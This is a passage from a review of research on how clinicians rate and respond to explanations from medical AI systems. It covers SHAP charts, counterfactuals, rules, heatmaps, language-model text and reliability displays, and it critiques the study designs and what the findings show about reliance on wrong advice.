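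The three kinds of explanation differed more in the written comments than in the ratings. Of the 24 comments on attribution, 15 were positive. Of the 23 on counterfactuals, 15 were negative, as were 12 of the 25 on rules. Yet of the 18 participants who wanted to see several kinds together, 15 chose counterfactuals, as many as chose attribution. Clinicians may find a counterfactual useful beside a chart even if they dislike it as the only explanation.

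Only 18 of the 39 participants (46%) preferred several types of explanation together, which is too few to support the preprint's conclusion that clinicians generally do. Of those 18, only 7 wanted all three types. Participants agreed much more about length. For attributions, 30 of 39 (77%) preferred a list of the top few inputs to a complete list, and for rules, 32 of 38 (84%) preferred a short list of conditions.

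Participants also rated how important explanations are, before and after the cases. The nurses' average stayed at 1.0, while the physicians' rose from 1.50 to 1.89, out of a maximum of 2. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use an explanation when they diagnose and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change. That is plausible, but they tested the two groups separately and report no test of whether the physicians' change was larger than the nurses'. The difference could also partly reflect where participants worked, since 16 of the 21 nurses were in Wisconsin and 10 of the 17 physicians were in Chicago.

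### The same attributions drawn in three ways

The survey by Brown and colleagues showed attributions and counterfactuals as graphs of measurements over time, but rules as text. Clinicians who rated rules lower may have disliked the rules themselves or just reading text. Keeping the explanation method the same and changing only how it is displayed would isolate the effect of format better.

Researchers compared three ways of drawing SHAP values for a model that estimates whether an intensive care patient will soon get worse and need a breathing tube: a force plot extended over time, a bar chart extended over time, and a heatmap. They recruited 206 clinicians through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, to answer factual questions about the charts and rate them. The clinicians rated the heatmap highest for clinical usefulness and fit with clinical work.

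Heatmaps suit this model because it uses little data. Ten measurements over 7 hours fill at most 70 cells, which a clinician can scan in a few seconds. The preference for heatmaps may not carry over to a model with 55 inputs, like the one in the survey by Brown and colleagues, unless developers shorten the list, as most participants in that survey wanted. Participants in the heart failure interviews preferred a SHAP bar chart, but none of them saw a heatmap, so the two findings don't conflict.

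### Understanding an explanation and acting on it

A clinician can understand an explanation and still not know what to do, so Bergomi and colleagues asked about the two separately. Their participants were ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The system predicted whether real COVID-19 patients who had come to the hospital's emergency department needed admission or could go home.

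The doctors saw three explanations for each patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a diagram of a Bayesian network. A post hoc method called AraucanaXAI fits the tree to cases similar to the patient's. The Bayesian network is a separate model that represents the links between findings and outcome as probabilities. Doctors rated from 1 to 6 whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. Two doctors with similar experience, one from each specialty, assessed each of the 50 cases.

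The two ratings usually rose and fell together, with a rank correlation above 0.45 overall. This may be because understandable explanations are easier to act on, or because doctors who like a chart rate it highly on everything. The correlation was weaker for the decision tree, at only 0.17 among emergency doctors and 0.27 among less experienced doctors, so many of them seem to have followed its logic without finding it helpful, or found it helpful without following its logic.

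SHAP was the overall favourite, though less clearly in emergency medicine. Infectious disease doctors chose it as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their cases, while emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. Two doctors, one from each specialty, talked through their reasoning while completing the survey. The emergency doctor said the trees resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors keep in their heads. The two doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. The Bayesian network scored lowest, and these two doctors often skipped it.

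The doctors often disagreed about individual cases, which these averages don't show. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. No pair of doctors reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, on any of the three explanations. Each pair combined two specialties, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in their work. The study included only ten doctors, all from one hospital, so the percentages could easily change in a larger study.

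### Text or chart

Rago and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format. All participants saw cancer risks predicted by QCancer. The explanations were a chart of SHAP values, a chart of values from Occlusion-1, the method that resets one input at a time, and a list of sentences giving the same Occlusion-1 values. Comparing the two charts tests the effect of content, since they share a format, and comparing the Occlusion-1 chart with the sentences tests the effect of format.

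The researchers ran the experiment with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at British universities, whose average age was 22. The students represented healthcare practitioners but had little of their experience, and Rago and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to experienced staff. Each participant saw the SHAP chart for two fictional patients and one of the Occlusion-1 formats for two others, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. The table gives the statistically significant differences.

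| Comparison | What differs | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart against SHAP chart | Content | None | Trust 0.57 higher |
| Occlusion-1 text against SHAP chart | Both | Understanding 0.80 higher, trust 0.46 higher | Understanding 0.67 higher |
| Occlusion-1 text against Occlusion-1 chart | Format | Understanding 1.06 higher | None |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public's answers support this, since people felt they understood the sentences better than a chart of the same numbers. But format alone made no clear difference to the students, and the only effect traceable to a single cause, their higher trust in the Occlusion-1 chart, came from content. With so few students in each comparison, the experiment could have missed a difference of half a point or more. It also didn't test whether sentences would have helped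 with SHAP, because the researchers saw no obvious way to put SHAP values into words that were both representative and easy to follow.

An older study suggests the opposite. In 2021, Alam and Mueller had 113 American undergraduates play patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated diagnostic system over six imaginary weeks. The system first suggested one disease, then another, and finally gave the correct diagnosis, coeliac disease. Each week, some students got a written account of the system's reasoning, some got the same account with charts of the likely diseases, and some got it with examples of similar patients. A control group got no explanation.

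The written account alone did not raise satisfaction above the control group's. Adding charts or examples raised it, but only in the middle two weeks, when the first diagnosis had failed and the next was in doubt. By the end, once the disease had been identified, all four groups were about equally satisfied.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. The QCancer experiment compared a chart with text that listed one number per line, much like a chart in words, and the public liked the text. Alam and Mueller compared connected prose with no explanation. Neither experiment involved working clinicians, but Barbu and colleagues cite one in which 63 surgeons and physicians considered advice on ordering blood products before an operation. Explanations in a clinician-friendly format scored higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust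 and usability. But rewriting a chart for clinicians probably changes its content as well as its format, so this result doesn't show whether words or pictures work better.

For monitoring, the timing of the explanations in the 2021 experiment may matter more than their format. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, all the patients were already at high risk when participants first saw them. A ward nurse, by contrast, may be following a patient whose score has just risen from 12% to 30%. If clinicians respond as the undergraduates did, she will value an explanation most at that moment and hardly at all on a night when the score is steady. A single overall rating for each explanation would average her opinions from those two situations.

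### Conversation or dashboard

Clinicians can also use their own words to ask for an explanation. Barbu and colleagues (October 2026) compared their conversational assistant for a heart disease model with a dashboard that showed charts in separate tabs. Both offered the same model, SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" calculations, so any difference should come from how people reached the explanations.

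Ten people took part online, but the researchers excluded five whose answers suggested they had used AI or taken part only for the money. The remaining five were mostly students in health subjects. They answered six questions with each interface and rated both from 1 to 5. The median difference was two points in favour of the assistant for ease of use, clarity and participants' sense of their own understanding. The interfaces tied on trust and willingness to use them again, and the participant with the most clinical experience rated them the same on every measure.

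When the assistant explained which factor had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants reported it correctly. When asked the same question about another patient on the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most to the model across all patients. The dashboard showed global and local explanations side by side, and two participants complained that they couldn't tell which one the question was about. A nurse who made this mistake could conclude that the same factor mattered most for every patient on the ward.

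The assistant also caused confusion about which model made the predictions. When asked, one participant named the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a simple decision tree. Someone who confuses the two may judge the prediction by how fluent the conversation is.

All three participants who gave interviews wanted the assistant and the dashboard combined in one tool. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic because it shows that the person using it has expertise. Another participant pointed out that Estonian doctors measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen. Five participants are too few for the scores to establish which interface is better, but faults like the mismatched units are worth fixing even if only one person notices them.

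### Why a preferred explanation may be neither faithful nor useful

Raters don't see the model's calculation, so they can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to that calculation. A simple control would be to slip in a false explanation, such as a chart computed for a different patient. If clinicians rated it as highly as the real ones, the ratings would not measure faithfulness. Brown, Bergomi, Rago and their colleagues did not include such a control.

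Bergomi and colleagues checked whether the outcome implied by each post hoc explanation matched the model's own prediction. It did in all 50 cases for SHAP and in 48 for the decision trees. SHAP will almost always pass this test, because its shares add up to the prediction by construction. The two SHAP charts for the man on the surgical ward would both pass, even though they rank his lactate and respiratory rate in opposite orders because they use different reference values. A clinician's preference between them would depend on which reason she found more convincing.

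Clinicians may also prefer an explanation that the model can't provide. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study based on clinical scenarios in which both physicians and people standing in for patients valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. The physicians' preference is unsurprising, since they routinely reason about causes. But attributions contain no causal account, so having a language model write one around them might well raise satisfaction while making the explanation less faithful.

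High ratings for understanding can be misleading too. After each explanation, Rago and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct description of what its percentages meant from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The medical students had rated their understanding of the SHAP chart at 6.2 out of 10, but the odds in the results imply that a typical student picked the right description only about 24% of the time. For Occlusion-1 the figure was about 39%. The students often misunderstood the percentages even though most could identify the most important factor, with 86% naming it correctly for at least three of the four patients.

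The test may have been scored a little too strictly for SHAP. One of the answers marked wrong described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the input. That is nearly right for SHAP, because the reference patient was a healthy 40-year-old with a very low cancer risk, but it is wrong for Occlusion-1. Even so, a student who can't tell the two meanings apart can't know whether the bars should add up to the prediction.

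Bergomi and colleagues showed each doctor a set of predictions, half of which were wrong. The doctors knew that some would be wrong but still agreed with 86% of them on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The three doctors who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often, 70% to 80% of the time, while the two who were sceptical of it agreed 90% of the time.

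Some of that agreement may be defensible. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and many of those cases seem to have been borderline. The doctors also gave their opinion only after seeing all three explanations and never recorded a decision beforehand, so it is impossible to tell whether the explanations persuaded them, or which one did. But the explanations they rated as understandable and helpful did not lead them to reject many of the wrong predictions.

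Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it affected what they did. If that holds generally, developers can't use ratings as an easier substitute for observing people's decisions.

Low ratings are easier to interpret than high ones. When doctors skip a Bayesian network because they can't follow it, it can't help them, however faithful it is, and a hospital has good reason to redesign it or leave it out. When they like a SHAP chart that takes 17 seconds to read, staff on a busy ward will probably look at it, but the rating doesn't show whether they will catch the model's mistakes.

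## What explanations do to decisions in controlled experiments

Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps clinicians catch a model's mistakes by having them judge a case, showing them the model's advice and asking them to judge the case again. Some participants get the advice alone and others get it with an explanation, or each participant gets advice with an explanation on some cases and without one on others. If the assignment is random, any systematic difference in second answers between the two conditions should come from the explanation.

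Isolating the effect of an explanation requires comparing explained advice with the same advice unexplained. A doctor who sees a correct diagnosis with a heatmap will usually do better than one who sees neither, but the diagnosis alone might have helped just as much. Some widely reported results compare explained advice with no advice.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, such as a risk, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

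$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 40%, sees the system's estimate of 60%, and revises hers to 55%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

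A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is better than the nurse's own estimate. Suppose someone had typed a respiratory rate of 24 instead of 14, and the model would have returned 20% with the correct value. Her weight of advice would still be 0.75, but her estimate would have moved from 20 to 35 percentage points above the corrected figure.

Even with a good system, the ideal weight is usually below 1, because the clinician's estimate contains information too. If the two make independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

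$$w=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

where σ<sub>c</sub> is the typical size of the clinician's error and σ<sub>s</sub> that of the system's. If she is typically off by 20 points and the system by 10, the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8. If they are equally accurate, it is 0.5. A useful explanation would raise her weight on cases where the system is accurate and lower it on the others, and an average over all cases can't show whether that happened.

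Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, ignored the sign of both differences in the calculation, so a nurse who starts at 40%, sees advice of 100% and drops to 20% gets the same score, 0.33, as one who rises to 60%. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, kept the sign and counted any move away from the advice as zero. They left out 72 of their 1,888 evaluations because the first estimate already equalled the advice, which makes the formula divide by zero.

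### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how often a clinician corrects a wrong answer after receiving right advice, and how often she keeps a right answer after receiving wrong advice. They can learn little about reliance from cases where she agreed with the advice from the start.

Suppose a doctor judges 50 scans, and the AI's advice is right for 40 of them. Before seeing the advice, she judges 28 of those 40 correctly, and 7 of the other 10. Only 19 scans can then show how much she relies on the advice: 12 where it could correct her and 7 where it could mislead her. The table gives invented results for advice with and without an explanation.

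| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects her own error after right advice | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Keeps her right answer after wrong advice | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Right final answers | 41 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The explanation made the doctor follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The number of decisions she got right stayed the same, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect. If the model later did worse on another hospital's patients, the same change in her behaviour would cause more errors than it prevented.

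A pilot for the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator gives an idea of how much clinicians could gain by knowing when to rely on a model. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) had eight clinicians judge whether ten synthetic patients were at high risk of a heart attack. Before any advice, the majority view was right for six patients, and the model was right for eight. The two were never wrong about the same patient, so anyone who knew when to follow the model could have judged all ten correctly. The team reported that accuracy and trust rose after the clinicians saw the model's advice, but the advice always came with an explanation, so the pilot can't separate the effect of one from the other.

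Researchers have no standard score for appropriate reliance. For example, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues devised a new one for their study of sonographers, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*.

### Opposite results from the same measure

Panigutti and Laxar both measured the weight of advice but reached different conclusions about explanations. Panigutti and colleagues recruited health workers through Prolific and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each participant estimated two patients' chances of soon having a heart attack. They saw only the system's prediction for one patient, but for the other they also saw which past diagnoses had most influenced the prediction, which missing diagnoses would have changed it, and a short written summary.

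The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so the typical participant did not change their estimate after unexplained advice. But the researchers had chosen only patients whose heart attacks the model had predicted correctly. Moving towards the advice was therefore always right, and an explanation that simply made people more compliant would have produced the same result.

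Laxar and colleagues gave 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna four hours to review the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care, saw the system's estimate, and revised their own. The median weight they gave the system's estimate was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

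The medians with an explanation are identical, so the two experiments differ in how people responded to unexplained advice. The form of the advice may be the reason, because an explanation adds more when the advice contains little information. In Vienna the system supplied a percentage, which a doctor can easily average with her own. Panigutti's participants also had to give a percentage, but the system only predicted that the patient would have a heart attack, which the researchers counted as advice of 100%. One doctor complained that the system gave no figure for how likely the heart attack was.

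The Vienna explanation was also fake. The researchers made a chart of influential factors, some of them fictional, and generated the values at random. Some doctors questioned it. The experiment therefore gives some reassurance that a meaningless chart doesn't make doctors more compliant, but it can't show how a faithful chart would affect them.

The overall median also doesn't show how the Vienna doctors used the advice. In 30% of cases, they didn't change their estimate. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, meaning they typically moved halfway toward the system's estimate. An explanation could lead doctors to partly follow some advice they would otherwise have ignored, and to ignore some they would have partly followed, without changing the overall median much.

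### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They were shown AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which for a biased model highlighted areas with no bearing on the disease.

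Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, even though they gave clinicians an unusually good chance to notice the fault. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is possible.

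Other errors can't be detected from the explanation. In a workshop before their pilot, Alattal and colleagues discussed a patient whom the model had wrongly classed as high risk with 97% confidence. The explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and a high weight. These are all sensible reasons to expect a heart attack, but the patient hadn't had one. A doctor who checked this explanation carefully would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

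*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., *Radiology*, 2024) compared two kinds of image explanation. The 220 participants were radiologists and doctors from emergency or internal medicine, and each read eight chest X-rays with AI advice. A local explanation marked the relevant part of the patient's own X-ray. A global explanation showed a typical image of the suggested condition. When the advice was right, doctors were right about 93% of the time with local explanations and 85% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were about 24% and 26%.

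Doctors also spent less time considering advice that came with a local explanation. This is efficient when the advice is correct, but doctors who check less may also miss errors. With either kind of explanation, most doctors followed the advice when it was wrong.

Breast radiologists had similar trouble in a more recent simulation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six of them read the same 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and later with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. They followed wrong recommendations more often than the field "may be comfortable admitting", according to the article. The design allows a direct comparison of AI advice with and without heatmaps for each image. But six readers is a very small sample, and they all went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the changes.

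### Stated trust and actual reliance

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found that clinicians can follow a system more while trusting it less. Strep throat is a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics, and telling it from a viral sore throat usually takes a swab. The researchers showed 121 American telehealth providers eight vignettes with photographs of the throat. The first four cases came with the Modified Centor score, a familiar rule that estimates the chance of strep from age and symptoms. The other four came with predictions from a mock AI system, along with either its performance figures, a bar chart of feature attributions, or photographs of similar cases.

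Participants agreed with the Centor score in 42% of cases and with the AI in 63% to 76%, depending on what was added to its prediction. Yet they rated their trust in the AI lower, at 4.62 to 4.82 out of 7, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score. The difference in trust was significant when performance figures or attributions were added, but not when similar cases were.

The difference in agreement is partly an artefact. The AI's advice was a plain "positive" or "negative", whereas the Centor score gave a likelihood of 11% to 17% even for patients who did have strep. A doctor who sees a 15% likelihood and answers "negative" is taking the score seriously, but the researchers counted that answer as disagreement. This difference in format also helps explain why participants detected only 10% of the infections with the Centor score and about 60% with the AI. The AI's advice was always right,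 and every group that saw it also received additional information, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

Participants' lower trust did affect one decision, whether to recommend a confirmatory test. For patients without strep, they recommended one in 30% of cases with the Centor score, 45% with the AI's performance figures and 51% with attributions. Many seem to have accepted the AI's diagnosis as the best guess but wanted a swab before acting on it. A researcher who recorded only the diagnosis would have missed this caution.

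In the two experiments on weight of advice, explanations affected trust and reliance differently. Panigutti's participants moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, but their trust ratings for the two versions of the system did not differ significantly (p = 0.881). Most were also dissatisfied with the explanation. In Vienna, the explanation raised trust but not reliance. When Laxar and colleagues contacted the doctors months later, those who remembered the systems gave the one with explanations a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the one without a median of 4, although both had supplied the same survival estimates.

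The Vienna doctors who said they trusted the software more did tend to give its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56). A trust questionnaire may therefore identify the people who rely most on a system without predicting how a new explanation will affect their decisions.

### Written explanations from a language model

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of explanation types. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Participants saw a prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, an early language model that can read images. GPT-4V justified a diagnosis that another network had made.

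In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The advice was right for 10 of every 12 images.

| Change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| Advice wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the advice more often, which improved their decisions overall because the advice was usually right. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate model, the explanation would stop helping once accuracy fell to about 58%, and below that people would do better with the prediction alone.

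The other experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin condition in each photograph, a much harder task. Their first choice was right for only 11.5% of images before they saw any advice. A plain prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a prediction with a written explanation by 17.7. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), although HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* concluded that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so adding the explanation could have seriously reduced accuracy, had no effect or improved it slightly.

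Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, because it barely changed their accuracy. But the physicians' accuracy was very low to begin with. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis still scored zero, so her score didn't show that the advice had influenced her. Members of the public started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more. Medical students who did the physicians' task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which supports the view that experience protects people but doesn't establish how well.

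The results for physicians' confidence were more encouraging. With written explanations, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported that the physicians "had a better sense of when to be confident". That could be useful, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a dermatologist. However, the comparison was with no AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. Xu and colleagues do report that when the advice was wrong, the other forms of support weakened the match between confidence and accuracy, while written explanations did not. A correlation also can't show whether the level of confidence was right, because a physician who was 30 points too confident about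 everything could still have a perfect correlation.

The timing of the advice also mattered. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. Among physicians given written explanations, this increased the share who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 percentage points, the largest for any explanation type. On a ward, the alert often arrives before the nurse has formed an opinion, so an experiment that asks for an independent answer first may underestimate how strongly written explanations influence clinicians at work.

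A language model can also explain the same diagnosis in different formats, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several with physicians reading radiology cases. Physicians diagnosed most accurately with step-by-step reasoning, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study. A differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely write themselves, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The familiar format may have made the advice look like a colleague's work, or the list may have suggested that someone had already considered the alternatives.

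### Annotated scans

In a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, visual annotations helped clinicians find bleeding in the brain, according to an October summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including other doctors and trainees, each reviewed 50 head CT scans under three conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and an annotated scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently an earlier report of the same trial, adds that the participants came from ten countries.

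Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.84. That would take a reader from about 70% of scans right to about 81%. The increase combines the effect of the annotations with that of being given the right answer, and it excludes scans where the advice was wrong. Readers rated annotated predictions as more useful than plain ones, but those ratings don't measure whether decisions improved. The annotations didn't significantly shorten reading times.

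The trial's other main finding was that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because right advice is more common. With 50 scans, a reader has 40 chances to reject right advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. If she rejects 15% of the right advice and accepts 40% of the wrong advice, she makes six mistakes of the first kind and four of the second. She is much worse at handling wrong advice, but under-reliance still causes more of her mistakes. If a hospital responded by urging her to trust the system more, she could easily become less able to notice its errors.

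There is better evidence that image explanations can help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). As specialists using a system built to give reasons like their own, they were well placed to check each reason against the image. A general practitioner would be less able to check a language model's explanation of an unfamiliar rash.

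### Showing how reliable the advice is

Developers can accompany a prediction with how often similar predictions are right, instead of explaining why the system made it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 272 American adults from Prolific, who were not clinicians. Participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They learned after each guess whether they were right and received a bonus for correct answers.

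One group worked without AI, and four received predictions that were right 80% of the time. To estimate how reliable the model was for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to separate the cases it got right from those it got wrong. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and participants saw how often the model had been right for that group.

| What participants saw | Average score |
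|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the system's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, by between one and two correct answers out of 40. This comparison is weakened because the researchers collected data from the group without AI separately and did not assign people to it at random. The last two groups also slightly beat the 80% that anyone could have scored by always following the system.

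*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by members of the same team and a hospital colleague, applies these results to physicians. It argues for showing the AI's performance on similar past cases and states that this was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results fit this claim poorly. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed its advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not significant. Showing the model's confidence, which is usually much easier to produce, also led to a slightly higher average score.

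The reliability information failed in those cases because it was wrong about them. The researchers had chosen half of the system's errors so that both figures would look reassuring. The same could happen in a hospital whenever a patient differs from earlier ones in a way the model's inputs don't capture.

Overall performance figures seem to help less. In the income experiment, showing people the model's overall accuracy made no significant difference. Telehealth providers who saw performance figures diagnosed strep about as well as those who saw attributions or similar cases, but they rated their understanding of the system lowest. An overall figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a clinician decide which prediction to doubt.

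On a surgical ward, a more specific message could read, "Of the last 50 patients with a similar warning, 12 deteriorated." The night nurse would learn that such warnings are usually false alarms but come true often enough to justify a visit. With only 50 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, and some of the other 38 may have stayed well because staff responded to the warning. An attribution chart might lead her to a mistyped respiratory rate, which this message wouldn't do. A system could reasonably show both, but researchers would need to test the combination with nurses before a hospital assumed it worked.

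### Why the results conflict

The experiments with clinicians differ in two features that largely determine what they can show.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Compared with unexplained advice? | Included wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | 28 | Yes | No |
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 | Yes | Not assessed |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | Yes | Yes |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 | No | Yes |
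| Gomez and colleagues | 121 | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 | Yes | Yes |
| Brain scan trial | 125 | Yes | Yes |

If the advice is always right, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often improves their answers, even an explanation with no useful content. If the advice is sometimes wrong, the result depends on how often it is wrong, which the researchers choose. An explanation can therefore look helpful when the advice is right 95% of the time and harmful when it is right 60% of the time, even if clinicians respond to the explanation in the same way.

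The difficulty of the task limits what an explanation can change. Physicians who recognise one rash in nine can gain a lot from correct advice and lose almost nothing from wrong advice, while the reverse is true of specialists who are usually right. Tasks also differ in whether a clinician can check the reasons for a prediction. A radiologist can look at the marked part of a scan and judge whether it shows blood, but a clinician can't confirm a 70% chance of survival by looking at a patient's record.

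Researchers have tested very different kinds of explanation, including random values on a chart, heatmaps that exposed a bias, and fluent paragraphs from a language model that had not made the diagnosis. When an unfaithful explanation fails to help, the problem may be that particular explanation rather than explaining predictions in general.

Many of the experiments are also too small to settle the question. Even with 457 clinicians, the estimated benefit of heatmaps for biased models was uncertain by about 5 percentage points in each direction. The experiments have the least data on wrong advice, which is the most important case for safety. Each of Xu's 153 physicians saw wrong advice for two or three images, or about 380 decisions in total and fewer than 100 for each type of explanation. Some effects that a hospital would care about may therefore have been reported as "no significant difference".

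## What happens in monitoring work and in systems in use

Vignettes leave out the other patients, earlier alerts, waiting colleagues and changing records that a nurse deals with on a ward. Any of these could affect whether she opens an explanation and what she does next.

Researchers have recreated some of these conditions, but rarely all at once. Doctors have treated a mannequin while a nurse waited for a prescription, sleep specialists have worked through hundreds of AI suggestions, and kidney doctors have searched records of many visits. No real patient was at risk in any of these studies. All the pressures are present on a working ward, but it is much harder to tell there what effect the explanation had.

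### Where intensive care doctors look

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked each doctor how much fluid to give over the next hour, and how much noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

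The recommendation appeared with four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

Doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704.

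The explanations did not clearly contribute to the extra attention that unsafe advice drew. They received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for more than a quarter of the extra fixations (76 of 258).

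The design also gave doctors little reason to study the explanations. The AI system was fictional, and each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they could not show why the system had recommended a dangerous dose. The experiment therefore shows that doctors can reject extreme advice without help from its explanation, but not whether a faithful explanation would help with a less obvious error.

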